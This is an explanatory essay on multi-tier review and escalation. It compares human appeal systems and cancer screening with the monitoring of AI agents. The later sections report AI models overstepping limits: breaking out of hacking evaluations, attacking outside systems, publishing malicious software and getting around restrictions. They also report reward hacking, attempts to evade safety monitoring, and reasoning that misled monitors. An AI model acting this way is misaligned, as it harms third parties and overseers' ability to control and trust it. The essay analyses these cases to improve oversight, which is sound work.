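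Fanconi and van der Schaar built a cascade of two language models and a person. In their main experiments, a small Llama model answers first, and one eight times its size serves as the second tier. The system then prompts a model to judge whether the answer is correct and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to get a confidence score, which it adjusts using 100 questions with known answers. If confidence is low, the larger model writes a new answer, and if uncertainty is too high, the question goes to a person. The larger model can also check the small model's answer, since reading an answer takes much less computation than writing one.

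They chose the thresholds to minimise

P(giving a wrong answer) + λ꜀ × computing cost + λₐ × P(referring to a person)

where the two λs set how much computing and referrals count. If computing were free, a λₐ of 0.05 would mean referring a question whenever the chance of error exceeded 5%, as in the benefit office. On general and medical questions, the cascade was in most cases more accurate than a single model, and it reduced costs.

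The system can also adjust its thresholds as it runs, using the correct answers people give to the questions it refers to them. But it gets no correction when it is confident and wrong, because no person sees the question.

### Alarms that nobody raises or hears

The same thing can happen in the benefit office. Suppose the clerk misreads a new regulation, so that 15% of the 800 claims that look easy are wrong instead of 2%. Errors among them rise from 16 to 120, but the clerk still sees no reason to refer any. Chow's rule fails here because it depends on the estimate of p, and the clerk's estimate is wrong.

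A separate classifier can catch mistakes that a model doesn't doubt, provided the classifier's training data contained similar ones. In *Cluster, Route, Escalate*, Moslem, Kacmajor and colleagues (2026) trained one on a cheaper model's past answers, each marked right or wrong. It reads each new answer and sends the question to a stronger model if the answer looks wrong. On two sets of telecommunications questions, their full system was more accurate than FrugalGPT, an earlier cascade, at the same cost per token. This is escalation by suspicion, though, because the lower tier no longer decides when to raise the alarm.

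Complaints from the people affected have gaps too. In the appeals example, suppose only 60 of the 100 wronged people realise that the court made a mistake, and only half of those can afford to appeal. The court would hear 30 appeals and correct 24 mistakes instead of 80. Some harms are also much harder to notice than others. The villagers in Olken's study, for example, seem to have had trouble noticing missing road materials.

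Making complaints free helps people who lack money, but it also removes the cost that discouraged weak complaints. Meta's Oversight Board can fully decide only a tiny share of the appeals it receives, so it needs another way to choose cases. Waiving fees only for people who can't afford them would still discourage weak complaints from everyone else.

Many errors have no victim who will complain. A claimant who receives too much money is unlikely to appeal, and when someone underpays tax, the loss to any other taxpayer is too small to notice. An agency that reviews only complaints will therefore correct wrongful refusals much more often than overpayments. Neither fees nor legal aid can fix this, so the agency also needs to check decisions that no one has challenged.

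Sometimes the lower tier raises the alarm and nobody hears it. In January 2026, Anthropic was testing an early version of its model Claude Opus 4.6 on a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve a secret from a target machine. The model accidentally gave the target a network address that conflicted with another machine's, which made the target unreachable and the exercise impossible. It recognised the problem and tried to abort, but a configuration error in the testing software made the command fail. It tried to give up seven more times.

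The model also kept looking for the secret. Although its instructions said it had no internet access, it found a way to get online, broke into an outside party's system, gained administrator access and read one person's private information. The run ended only when the model used up its token budget. Anthropic discovered the incident in August while reviewing old transcripts.

A working abort command would probably have prevented the break-in. But the model was trying to abandon an impossible task, and it never raised an alarm about attacking an outsider. It mentioned that the target might be an unrelated third party in only 1% of its recorded reasoning steps, and it never questioned in them whether it had permission. When Anthropic later replayed parts of the run and asked the model whether it was authorized, it always answered yes.

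A company could fix the broken abort command fairly cheaply by sending every abort attempt to a person through a channel separate from the testing software, and by testing that channel before each run. This fix would not have helped with the question of permission, because the model had no doubts to report.

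## The case for reviewing everything, and what load does to reviewers

If a reviewer looks at every case, nobody has to raise an alarm. Anthropic took about seven months to notice its runaway hacking test. At the time, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it ran automated reviews only after the fact and on only a sample of most evaluation transcripts. People who favour full review argue that all the other views share a weakness, because any rule for choosing cases leaves some unreviewed, and nobody learns about the errors in those.

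They also make a moral argument. Someone refused asylum cares about their own case, and an audit of a representative 5% of refusals probably won't include it. On this view, the state owes each person a second look, even if it rarely changes the result. The usual objection is that this would be too expensive, but that objection is weaker now that a monitor can read a million actions a day without fatigue.

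### Full review in law and in software

The oldest legal form of the idea is the appeal as of right, which the higher court must decide even if it finds the case uninteresting. The US federal courts of appeals hear most of their cases this way. But this guarantees a review only to people who ask for one, so the higher court doesn't see errors that nobody appeals.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much. Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

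These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as toys and lifts.

The Act generally requires that a person be able to step in, which is much less than requiring a person to check every output. It comes closest to requiring full human review for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by matching faces on camera against a watchlist. With some exceptions, nobody may act on such a match until two people have separately confirmed it.

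In software, full review means monitoring every action. After its incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that monitors its internal hacking tests as they run. If a model tries to break out of the test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its agents.

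### Spreading the same time more thinly

Human reviewers have limited time, so reviewing every case leaves less time for each one. Suppose 5,000 cases arrive each day, 50 of them bad, and the reviewers have a total of 5,000 minutes a day. They recognise 90% of the bad cases they review if they spend ten minutes on each case, but only 20% if they spend one. Suppose also that a score can pick out the 500 most suspicious cases, which include 30 of the bad ones.

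| Plan | Cases read | Minutes each | Bad cases among them | Bad cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 5,000 | 1 | 50 | 10 |
| Read a random tenth | 500 | 10 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Read the most suspicious tenth | 500 | 10 | 30 | 27 |

With these figures, glancing at every case beats carefully reading a random tenth, and would do so as long as reviewers recognised more than 9% of bad cases when given a minute per case. To beat careful reading of the most suspicious tenth, they would have to recognise more than 54%. So full human review makes sense only if no useful score exists and hurried reviewers still notice a fair share of what careful ones would.

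### The immigration board after 2002

The Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the US Justice Department, hears appeals from immigration judges' decisions, many of them brought by people facing deportation. Panels of three members used to decide most appeals. New appeals nearly doubled from 14,233 in fiscal year 1994 to 28,146 in 1998, and the Justice Department (1999) responded with a "streamlined" procedure that let a single member affirm the judge's decision without writing an opinion if the result was correct, any errors were harmless and the case raised no substantial new question.

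In February 2002 the board still had 57,949 pending cases, 13,707 of them more than three years old. That August the Justice Department's *Board of Immigration Appeals* (2002), a much broader rule, made single-member decisions the norm. It also required the board to accept an immigration judge's findings of fact unless they were clearly wrong and cut the board from 23 members to 11.

The backlog fell by half, to about 28,000 cases in January 2006, although more than 40,000 new appeals and other matters arrived each year. That was about 15 per working day for each of the 11 members. Judge Lynch (2003), writing for a federal appeals court, noted that the board member who rejected a Lebanese man's asylum appeal had decided over 50 cases in one day, about one every ten minutes. The court upheld the streamlined procedure anyway, partly because federal judges could still examine the immigration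 judge's reasoning.

Another appeal, by a refugee named Smriko, raised the question of whether refugees lose that status when they become permanent residents. One board member affirmed the decision against him without an opinion. The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that this was arbitrary and broke the board's own rules. Affirming without an opinion also left the question unanswered, though the board's job includes interpreting immigration law. A reviewer who chose cases by importance would probably have kept this one for a full hearing.

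Many more people then took their cases to federal court. Palmer, Yale-Loehr and Cronin (2005), in *Why Are So Many People Challenging Board of Immigration Appeals Decisions in Federal Court?*, found that the share of board decisions challenged there rose from about 5% to about 25%. The growth was sharpest in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and much of the West. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Speedier Rate of Deportation Rulings Assailed* that the court's clerk expected its immigration cases might exceed 3,000 in 2002. The broader rule came out only in late August, so part of the rise must have come earlier, when the board was already using the 1999 procedure more.

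One person who appealed was a Thai woman who had been a victim of a sweatshop in El Monte, California. Prosecutors had promised the victims special immigration status for helping to investigate it. When the prosecutors learned that the board had ordered her deportation, they asked the immigration service to have the case reopened.

The surge does not prove that the board's decisions got worse. The government pointed out that federal courts still upheld more than 90% of those they reviewed, and that the reversal rate had not changed significantly. But when people challenge more decisions, a steady rate means that courts overturn more of them. If people used to challenge 50 of every 1,000 decisions and courts overturned 10% of those, the number overturned would rise from five to 25 once people challenged 250. If the first 50 had been the strongest cases, the extra 200 should have been weaker,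 and the reversal rate should have fallen.

More errors by the board would explain why the rate held steady. But some people may instead have appealed mainly because a court case can delay deportation, and others may have had good cases all along but lacked a lawyer. The figures are only moderate evidence that quality fell, and better evidence that the reform moved work from a cheaper tier to a more expensive one.

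Some of the harm would never appear in court figures. A critical study published by AILA, the American Immigration Lawyers Association, notes that many people can't afford a federal case or don't know how to bring one, and that the courts may not review many kinds of immigration decision. For these people the board is the last tier. The study also reports that independent auditors had called the narrower 1999 procedure an "unqualified success" only two months before the Attorney General announced the broader one. Under the 1999 procedure, the board still heard every appeal, but it saved time on those a member thought could not succeed and kept the panels for the rest.

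The load also grew one level below the board. The Washington Times (2008) reported complaints from judges and lawyers that immigration cases were hastily decided and poorly argued. The country's 223 immigration judges handled 334,607 cases in the previous fiscal year, about 1,500 each, up from about 1,235 each in 2000, when there were 206 judges.

### Checking the veterans' board's drafts

While the immigration board gave each case less attention, the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits, added a check. For nearly 15 years, a team of full-time lawyers reviewed a random 5–10% of judges' draft opinions. If the team found a legal error, it wrote the judge a memo so that the judge could correct the opinion before issuing it. The programme was meant to measure accuracy and reduce reversals by the court above.

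The drafts were chosen for review at random, so any later difference between reviewed and unreviewed decisions would be due to the review. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared the two groups across nearly 600,000 cases. Veterans appealed, and the court reversed, about as often in both groups. The estimates are precise enough to rule out a substantial benefit.

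The board decided 85,288 cases in 2018, up 62% from 52,661 in 2017, and still reported 94% accuracy for 2018, according to *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, from SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute. But *Veterans' Benefits*, a 2002 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, had found that in over half of appeals, the federal court that hears veterans' cases either granted benefits the board had denied or sent the case back.

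Both figures can be true. If veterans appealed 5% of decisions and the court faulted 60% of those, it would have faulted only 3% of all decisions. The random comparison is stronger evidence against the programme because it doesn't depend on who chose to appeal. If reviewers had been finding the errors the court cared about and judges had been correcting them, the reviewed decisions would have done better in court.

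Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme probably failed by design, because meeting the accuracy target conflicted with correcting errors. Every error the team recorded lowered the accuracy figure by which the board judged itself. Stanford Law School's *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* reports that David Ames, a co-author who had once overseen the process, came to doubt its value. He thought the board's talented lawyers should have been working to reduce errors instead of producing an arbitrary number.

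*Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a companion article based partly on interviews with senior officials at three federal agencies, found deep disagreement about what quality review was for. Measuring errors and correcting them require different incentives. A measuring team should count every error by a fixed standard, and nobody should reward it for a low count. A correcting team should spend its time where a memo is most likely to change the result.

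The board still checks a random sample of drafts each month. GAO found in 2023 that the board had not fully assessed why common errors happen. According to GAO, the board is responding to its recommendations by developing monthly reports that show judges which of their decisions the court sent back. These reports should at least give judges feedback from a tier with no stake in the board's accuracy rate.

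### Asking the user every time

The reviewers at both boards were lawyers doing their main job, but when Claude Code asks for permission before each command, the reviewer is a programmer busy with something else. Users approved 93% of these requests in Anthropic's earlier figures and 97% in newer ones. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. The study of paid testers, who caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, is more direct evidence.

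Those testers also got worse as they went on. According to Anthropic, they refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more other requests. The monitor's rate stayed flat. Some of the drop may reflect differences between testers, since those who got through more requests may have been quicker to click. But even 17% is low, so shorter sessions would not have made these testers good reviewers.

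Users also find ways to avoid being asked. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands, and many of these permissions were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks turned off. A rule that a person must approve every action can therefore leave many actions unreviewed.

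Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, replaces the user's review with the two-stage monitor described earlier. The company examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An action counted as seriously harmful if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. The comparison is weaker than the experiment with testers because users had chosen their own mode and another model graded the harm, but it points the same way.

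### Flags that reviewers dismissed

Anthropic's own specialists had a similar problem. AI companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts practice tasks, called environments, and an automatic score rewards success. A faulty environment may reward cheating, for example by giving full marks to a program that passes the tests without doing the job. An automated system at Anthropic reviewed every environment before and during training, but a person had to rule on each flag.

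By spring 2026 the company was making environments faster than it could vet them, and faults were accumulating faster than it could filter or fix them. In some cases the monitor correctly flagged a faulty environment, but the human reviewers in the tier above dismissed the flag as a false alarm, which left the environment in training longer than it should have been.

An overloaded queue keeps growing. If 120 flags arrive each day and people can properly judge 100, 600 are waiting after a month. The organization can add reviewers, spend less time on each flag or reduce the number that arrive. The immigration board could not stop people appealing, so it cut the time per case. Anthropic could control what arrived, and in April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after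 fixing them. It also rebuilt its review process and has since been tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

To find out what such faults could do, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In hacking simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack outside systems, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat. The company's released models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations. Since the experiment concentrated 80 bad environments in one training run, it doesn't show how much harm a few wrongly dismissed flags would do. But it does show that the faults the reviewers were judging were more serious than untidy test code.

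### Whether the higher tier is better at all

Escalation assumes that the next reviewer is more likely to be right. That is hard to establish for judgments where nobody knows the right answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied one such judgment, choosing between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Each researcher scored proposals alone, spending about six minutes on each, then discussed disagreements with a partner and revised the scores.

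Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of other researchers 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion alone didn't help, as agreement afterwards was 49%. Agreement was clearly above chance, at 68%, only when the researcher had discussed the proposals and reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs in which one proposal scored at least two points higher than the other. They estimate that experts agree on these pairs 77% of the time.

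Claude Fable 5 did best of the AI models in the August 2026 results, matching the experts' choice on 60% of these pairs. The others scored as low as about 41%, and none of them was clearly better than chance. Some models changed their probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more computing time to reason. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the ranking means little.

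One commenter on *TASTE* objected that the researchers could discuss their judgments while the models could not. Also, the 77% measures agreement among experts, who could all be wrong about which research will turn out well. And Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions.

People are the better tier for this kind of judgment, but they did well only on cases with a clear difference, after talking to a colleague, and when they felt sure of their answer. A single expert working through a queue at six minutes per proposal would have been nearly useless as a second opinion. An organization that escalates hard judgments to people therefore needs to send them few enough to leave time to discuss each one, and let them say when they can't tell.

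### A machine on every action and a person on a few

Most of this evidence counts against asking people to review everything, and much less against a system in which a machine checks every risky action and people see very few of them. In auto mode, the user takes over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. When nobody is there to ask, the system stops the agent instead. If the monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, an agent would have to take about 5,000 of them before false alarms alone reached 20. Blocks do little harm, because the agent can usually find a safer way to do the job.

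Some of the actions blocked inside Anthropic would have done serious damage. After an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, an agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Another agent tried to kill processes and delete jobs across a computing cluster, which would have ended training runs on hundreds of processors. A tired user might well have approved either action.

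The three-block rule is weaker against an agent that keeps trying. The full monitor catches about 83% of real dangerous actions. If its mistakes were independent, it would block three dangerous attempts in a row only 57% of the time (0.83³), leaving a 43% chance that at least one got through before the user heard about it. If the monitor treated all three attempts the same way because they were so alike, the chance would be 17%. Checking every action therefore still misses a substantial share of dangerous ones. Anthropic replayed three of its hacking incidents and reported that auto mode would have blocked two. It also had to scan 481 million old transcripts to look for others.

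In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), the agent would overwrite the project's shared history, and the monitor would treat the request as permission. The user is the best person to correct this mistake, because they know what they meant. A better rule might be to ask them whenever an action is plainly destructive and their permission is in doubt, without waiting for three blocks, though this would add some interruptions. Anthropic has not yet found a fix for these misses whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and it still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

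An automated check is a weaker answer to the moral argument for full review. A person refused asylum may reasonably want another person to look at the case, however good the monitor is. An agency could run a monitor on every decision and also let anyone who was refused demand a human review. The monitor would check for errors that nobody complains about, such as overpayments, and human reviewers would spend their time on those who asked. But if most of those refused asked, the agency would be in the same position as the immigration board.

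Users' attention also seems to depend on what they have to review. Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for a whole task before starting work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests to run a single command. Many rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, since a user may want the job done another way. But users are evidently reading the plans, and one plan can cover dozens of commands that they would otherwise have approved one at a time.

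## Whether a cheap first check sees what matters

Escalating the most suspicious cases works only if bad cases look suspicious to the first tier. Complaints and full machine review have a similar weakness, because a person or a monitor still has to recognise the harm.

The usual evidence for trusting a first check is its recall, measured on cases that somebody already knew were bad. The 83% for Anthropic's two-stage monitor is one example. It is much harder to find out how a check does on bad cases that nobody knows about.

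### Cases with no recorded outcome

Suppose a benefit office decides 10,000 claims a year. A first check escalates 500 of them to a specialist, who finds that the office got 300 wrong. If the specialist is always right, the office now knows which of those 500 decisions were correct. It doesn't know whether the other 9,500 were correct, because the first check rated those claims as safe and didn't send them to the specialist.

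The office can calculate the check's precision, which is 300 out of 500, or 60%. It can't calculate the recall, because it doesn't know how many decisions were wrong in total. If the other 9,500 decisions are all correct, the recall is 100% and the office's error rate is 3%. If 700 of them are wrong, the recall is 30% and the error rate is 10%. In principle, the office's records are consistent with any error rate from 3% to 98%.

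Those records also wouldn't change if clerks misread a new rule and made more mistakes that the first check rated as safe. Random audits would reveal mistakes that the first check misses, as they do for the IRS. Without them, an organization has to wait for missed cases to surface or search its old files.

### Same error rate, different reversal rates

Many organizations judge their lower tier by its reversal rate instead. Imagine two benefit offices that each get 10% of their decisions wrong, and an appeal board that makes no mistakes. The first office mostly makes arithmetic mistakes, which claimants can spot. The second mostly misjudges medical evidence, which few claimants can assess, so its appeals come largely from disappointed claimants whose claims it decided correctly.

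| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Appeals against wrong decisions | 400 | 100 |
| Appeals against correct decisions | 100 | 400 |
| Reversal rate | 80% | 20% |
| Wrong decisions left in place | 600 | 900 |

The two offices make equally many mistakes, but the second leaves more of them uncorrected. Someone who compared only their reversal rates would wrongly conclude that the first office was four times as bad.

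Write e for the error rate, a for the share of wrong decisions that reach the higher tier, and g for the share of correct decisions that do. Then

reversal rate = ea / (ea + (1 − e)g)

This is the formula for precision, with the error rate in place of the base rate. So a reversal rate measures the precision of whatever process escalated the cases, and it can change when a or g changes, even if the lower tier's work stays the same.

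In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), George Priest and Benjamin Klein studied a version of this problem in lawsuits, asking what the few disputes that reach judgment can reveal about the many that settle. Suppose a plaintiff sues for $100,000, and a trial would cost each side $15,000 more than settling. A plaintiff who puts the chance of winning at p will accept any offer above $100,000p − $15,000. A defendant who puts the plaintiff's chance at q will pay up to $100,000q + $15,000. They can therefore settle unless p is more than 30 percentage points higher than q.

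If a case is clearly strong or clearly weak, the two sides' estimates will be close and they will settle. A gap of 30 points is likely mainly when the facts fall near the legal dividing line, so the disputes that go to trial cluster there. Priest and Klein concluded that plaintiffs would tend to win about half of those trials, as long as both sides had the same amount at stake and could estimate their chances fairly accurately.

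This remains true even if judges become much more favourable to plaintiffs. Both sides adjust their estimates and settle the cases that have become clear, so a new set of close cases goes to trial, and plaintiffs still win about half of them. The win rate changes when one side has more at stake. A manufacturer that fears a hundred similar lawsuits will settle the cases it expects to lose, so plaintiffs will win fewer than half of the cases that go to trial.

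The prediction of one half depends on conditions that many review systems don't meet. Shavell puts the failure rate of American appeals at about three-quarters, while the Supreme Court overturns about three-quarters of the rulings it reviews in full. But the reasoning still applies wherever people sort out the obvious cases before the higher tier sees them. If clerks correct plain mistakes as soon as a claimant telephones, only doubtful decisions go to appeal, and the reversal rate mostly reflects how doubtful those decisions are.

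### Cancers that surface between screenings

Breast cancer screening is unusual because many of its misses eventually become visible. A tumour that screening fails to find may grow until it causes symptoms, and doctors then call it an interval cancer. Gommers and colleagues define an interval cancer as one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of the last scheduled round. Counting these cancers helps show what happened to women whom the first check rated as safe.

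The Swedish MASAI trial used this to test a cascade. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to standard screening, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a program scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

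| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Recall | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. That is about the drop to expect if 12% of examinations had two readers and the rest had one.

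The interval cancers took time to appear. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without, with a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both groups. These results were reassuring, but the number of cancers found doesn't show how many the readers missed.

The final figures come from HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) and epocrates, a medical reference service. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not meaningfully worse than double reading, and it succeeded, but it did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. The rates work out to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the double-reading group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did have fewer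 interval cancers that were invasive, large or of the more aggressive types.

Recall here is the cancers found at screening divided by those found plus the interval cancers, so for the AI group it is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Recall rose mostly because screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Without AI, most of the women with an extra diagnosis would presumably have been diagnosed at a later screening, or in some cases never have had symptoms. The expert panel thinks the extra detection was a real benefit because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

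The trial doesn't isolate the effect of the selection rule because, according to Lund University, the program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. These marks may account for much of the extra detection. A different trial, ScreenTrustCAD, hid its program's results from the radiologists and used the program as an independent third reader. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, an examination that scored above a set threshold went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This also did better than ordinary double reading, but it required an additional check rather than reducing the number of checks.

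Radiologists in MASAI still read every mammogram. If a mammogram scored low, one radiologist read it instead of two, so a tumour that the program missed could still be found. The result is good evidence for giving low-scoring cases less expert attention, but much weaker evidence for giving them none, which is what happens to tax returns and AI actions that score low.

There are signs that giving them none would be risky. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of one AI program, the older of which MASAI used. On past mammograms, the older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the figures were 45.0% and 44.5%. A developer who tested the update only on cancers that radiologists had caught would have reported a clear improvement,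 even though the program was no better at picking out the ones they missed.

If about a quarter of cancers are interval cancers, as in MASAI's standard group, the newer version would give its top score to about 81% of all cancers instead of 93.5%. But not every interval cancer is a reader's mistake. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) studied the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers. Two radiologists sorted them into false negatives, cases with minimal signs, and true negatives, in which the earlier mammogram showed the reader no sign of cancer. A first check that uses only the image can't catch a cancer that isn't visible in it.

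### Anthropic's search of its old transcripts

When an AI agent harms an outsider, the harm may never be discovered unless someone looks for it, because the victim may not notice it or may not know whom to tell. Anthropic therefore had to search for such cases in 2026, and the search itself became a layered review.

Until July, it monitored its internal coding agents most closely. It watched some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it only reviewed a sample of transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) afterwards. Its hacking exercises may have seemed to need little monitoring, because the models were attacking fictional companies in environments that were supposed to be sealed. In the three-band example, these exercises would have been in the low band.

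On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic began to check its own records, and by the next day it had found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organization's systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 runs in which the model could have had internet access. The incidents involved three models and six runs, and the earliest dated from April.

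Anthropic went looking for the six runs because of another company's disclosure. Neither complaints nor sampling had revealed them. The first two affected organizations it reached had not noticed anything. A random 5% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had only about a one in four chance of including any of the six, and Anthropic would have had to read about 11% of the runs for an even chance.

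The first scan also missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, because Anthropic had relied on an AI agent's search to find the relevant ones quickly. The company found the missing set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent AI evaluation organization. It contained a fourth incident, the January run in which the model kept trying to abort. A better reviewer would not have caught this incident in the first scan, because the search never passed those transcripts on for review.

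Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from evaluations unrelated to hacking, from training environments, and from agents working for other agents. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and kept 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

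The first stage looked for signs of internet access, which a model needs to break into a stranger's systems over the internet, so it didn't have to recognise misconduct. A check like this can be crude and still have high recall, and the model's own account of its actions has little effect on the result. But it covers only one kind of harm, and would miss an agent that deleted its own company's files without accessing the internet.

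Finding all four known incidents again is encouraging, but four is a small test. A scan with a recall of only 47% would find all four about one time in 20. All four also came from exercises built by the same outside partner, and Anthropic already knew what they looked like, so an unfamiliar incident might have been harder to find. Random sampling could not rule out missed incidents unless reviewers read an impractical number of transcripts. Even if they read 3 million of the 472 million transcripts that the first stage set aside and found no incidents, there could still be more than 400 among the rest.

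The scan's result also does not rule out milder cases. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several, including a model that submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and one that got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal effect and were much less severe than the break-ins.

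The number of incidents a company knows about depends on how hard it looks as well as how its models behave. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that legal duties to report serious incidents begin only once a company knows about them, and that almost no other developer could search on this scale. A company that searched less could report fewer incidents and appear safer.

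### Monitors tested on the incidents

Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. Its blocking monitors, recently built to detect escapes from test environments, caught this behaviour reliably. This result is less impressive because the company built them in response to these incidents.

The classifiers that stop customers from using Claude for hacking would also have caught all three. They flagged each exercise within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack. When they scored only the model's actions, they flagged more than 40% of turns, but many of those turns came before the model had reached the public internet. Such flags don't distinguish real break-ins from ordinary hacking exercises, and Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers in hacking evaluations because they flag so much.

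Auto mode and an offline monitor gave more informative results. The offline monitor is mainly meant to catch catastrophic sabotage. It reads transcripts afterwards, using a prompted Claude model followed by a second filter.

| Model in the incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Would probably have missed it, with about 1% of actions flagged |
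| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Would have caught it, with about 50% of actions flagged during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Would have caught it, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm |

In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published malicious software to a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the real internet as a simulation. The offline monitor read this reasoning and concluded that the activity was permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, the share of actions it flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

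People had made a similar mistake. In July, Anthropic reported that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them.

Anthropic's later experiments show that the model's reasoning was a poor guide. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action on its own, without the rest of the transcript, and the copies classified 79% of the results as evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly contained that classification for only about 1% of them.

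In another experiment, researchers replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the software, and added evidence that the internet was real. With this evidence, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%.

The model's stated beliefs did have some bearing on its actions, though. When a message stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never published the software by its original route. Anthropic also found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading, and an explanation can mislead a monitor even if the model doesn't intend it to.

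### Explanations and actions

Monitors shouldn't ignore explanations altogether. In the internal research model's incident, auto mode blocked only 7% of actions, perhaps because the attack looked like an ordinary exercise, which auto mode was instructed not to block. The offline monitor caught the incident because the model eventually realised that its target was real and wrote about the harm in its reasoning. The monitor didn't flag the actions or their results, so without that reasoning it would probably have missed the case.

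The two results are compatible if monitors treat admissions and reassurances differently. A model's statement that it has harmed a real company is a good reason to escalate the case, since harmless runs rarely contain one, but a statement that everything is simulated is a much weaker reason to let the case go.

Likelihood ratios show how weakly a model's claim that its situation is fake supports its innocence. Anthropic built simulated versions of these exercises in which the only solution was out of bounds, and Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. In every harmful run, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake. If all harmful runs contain such a claim, its likelihood ratio for harm is 1 divided by the share of harmless runs that contain it, which is at least 1. The claim therefore could not count as evidence of innocence in these tests, however sincere it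 sounded. The environments really were simulated, so the figures may not carry over to the real internet, but the Mythos 5 incident followed the same pattern.

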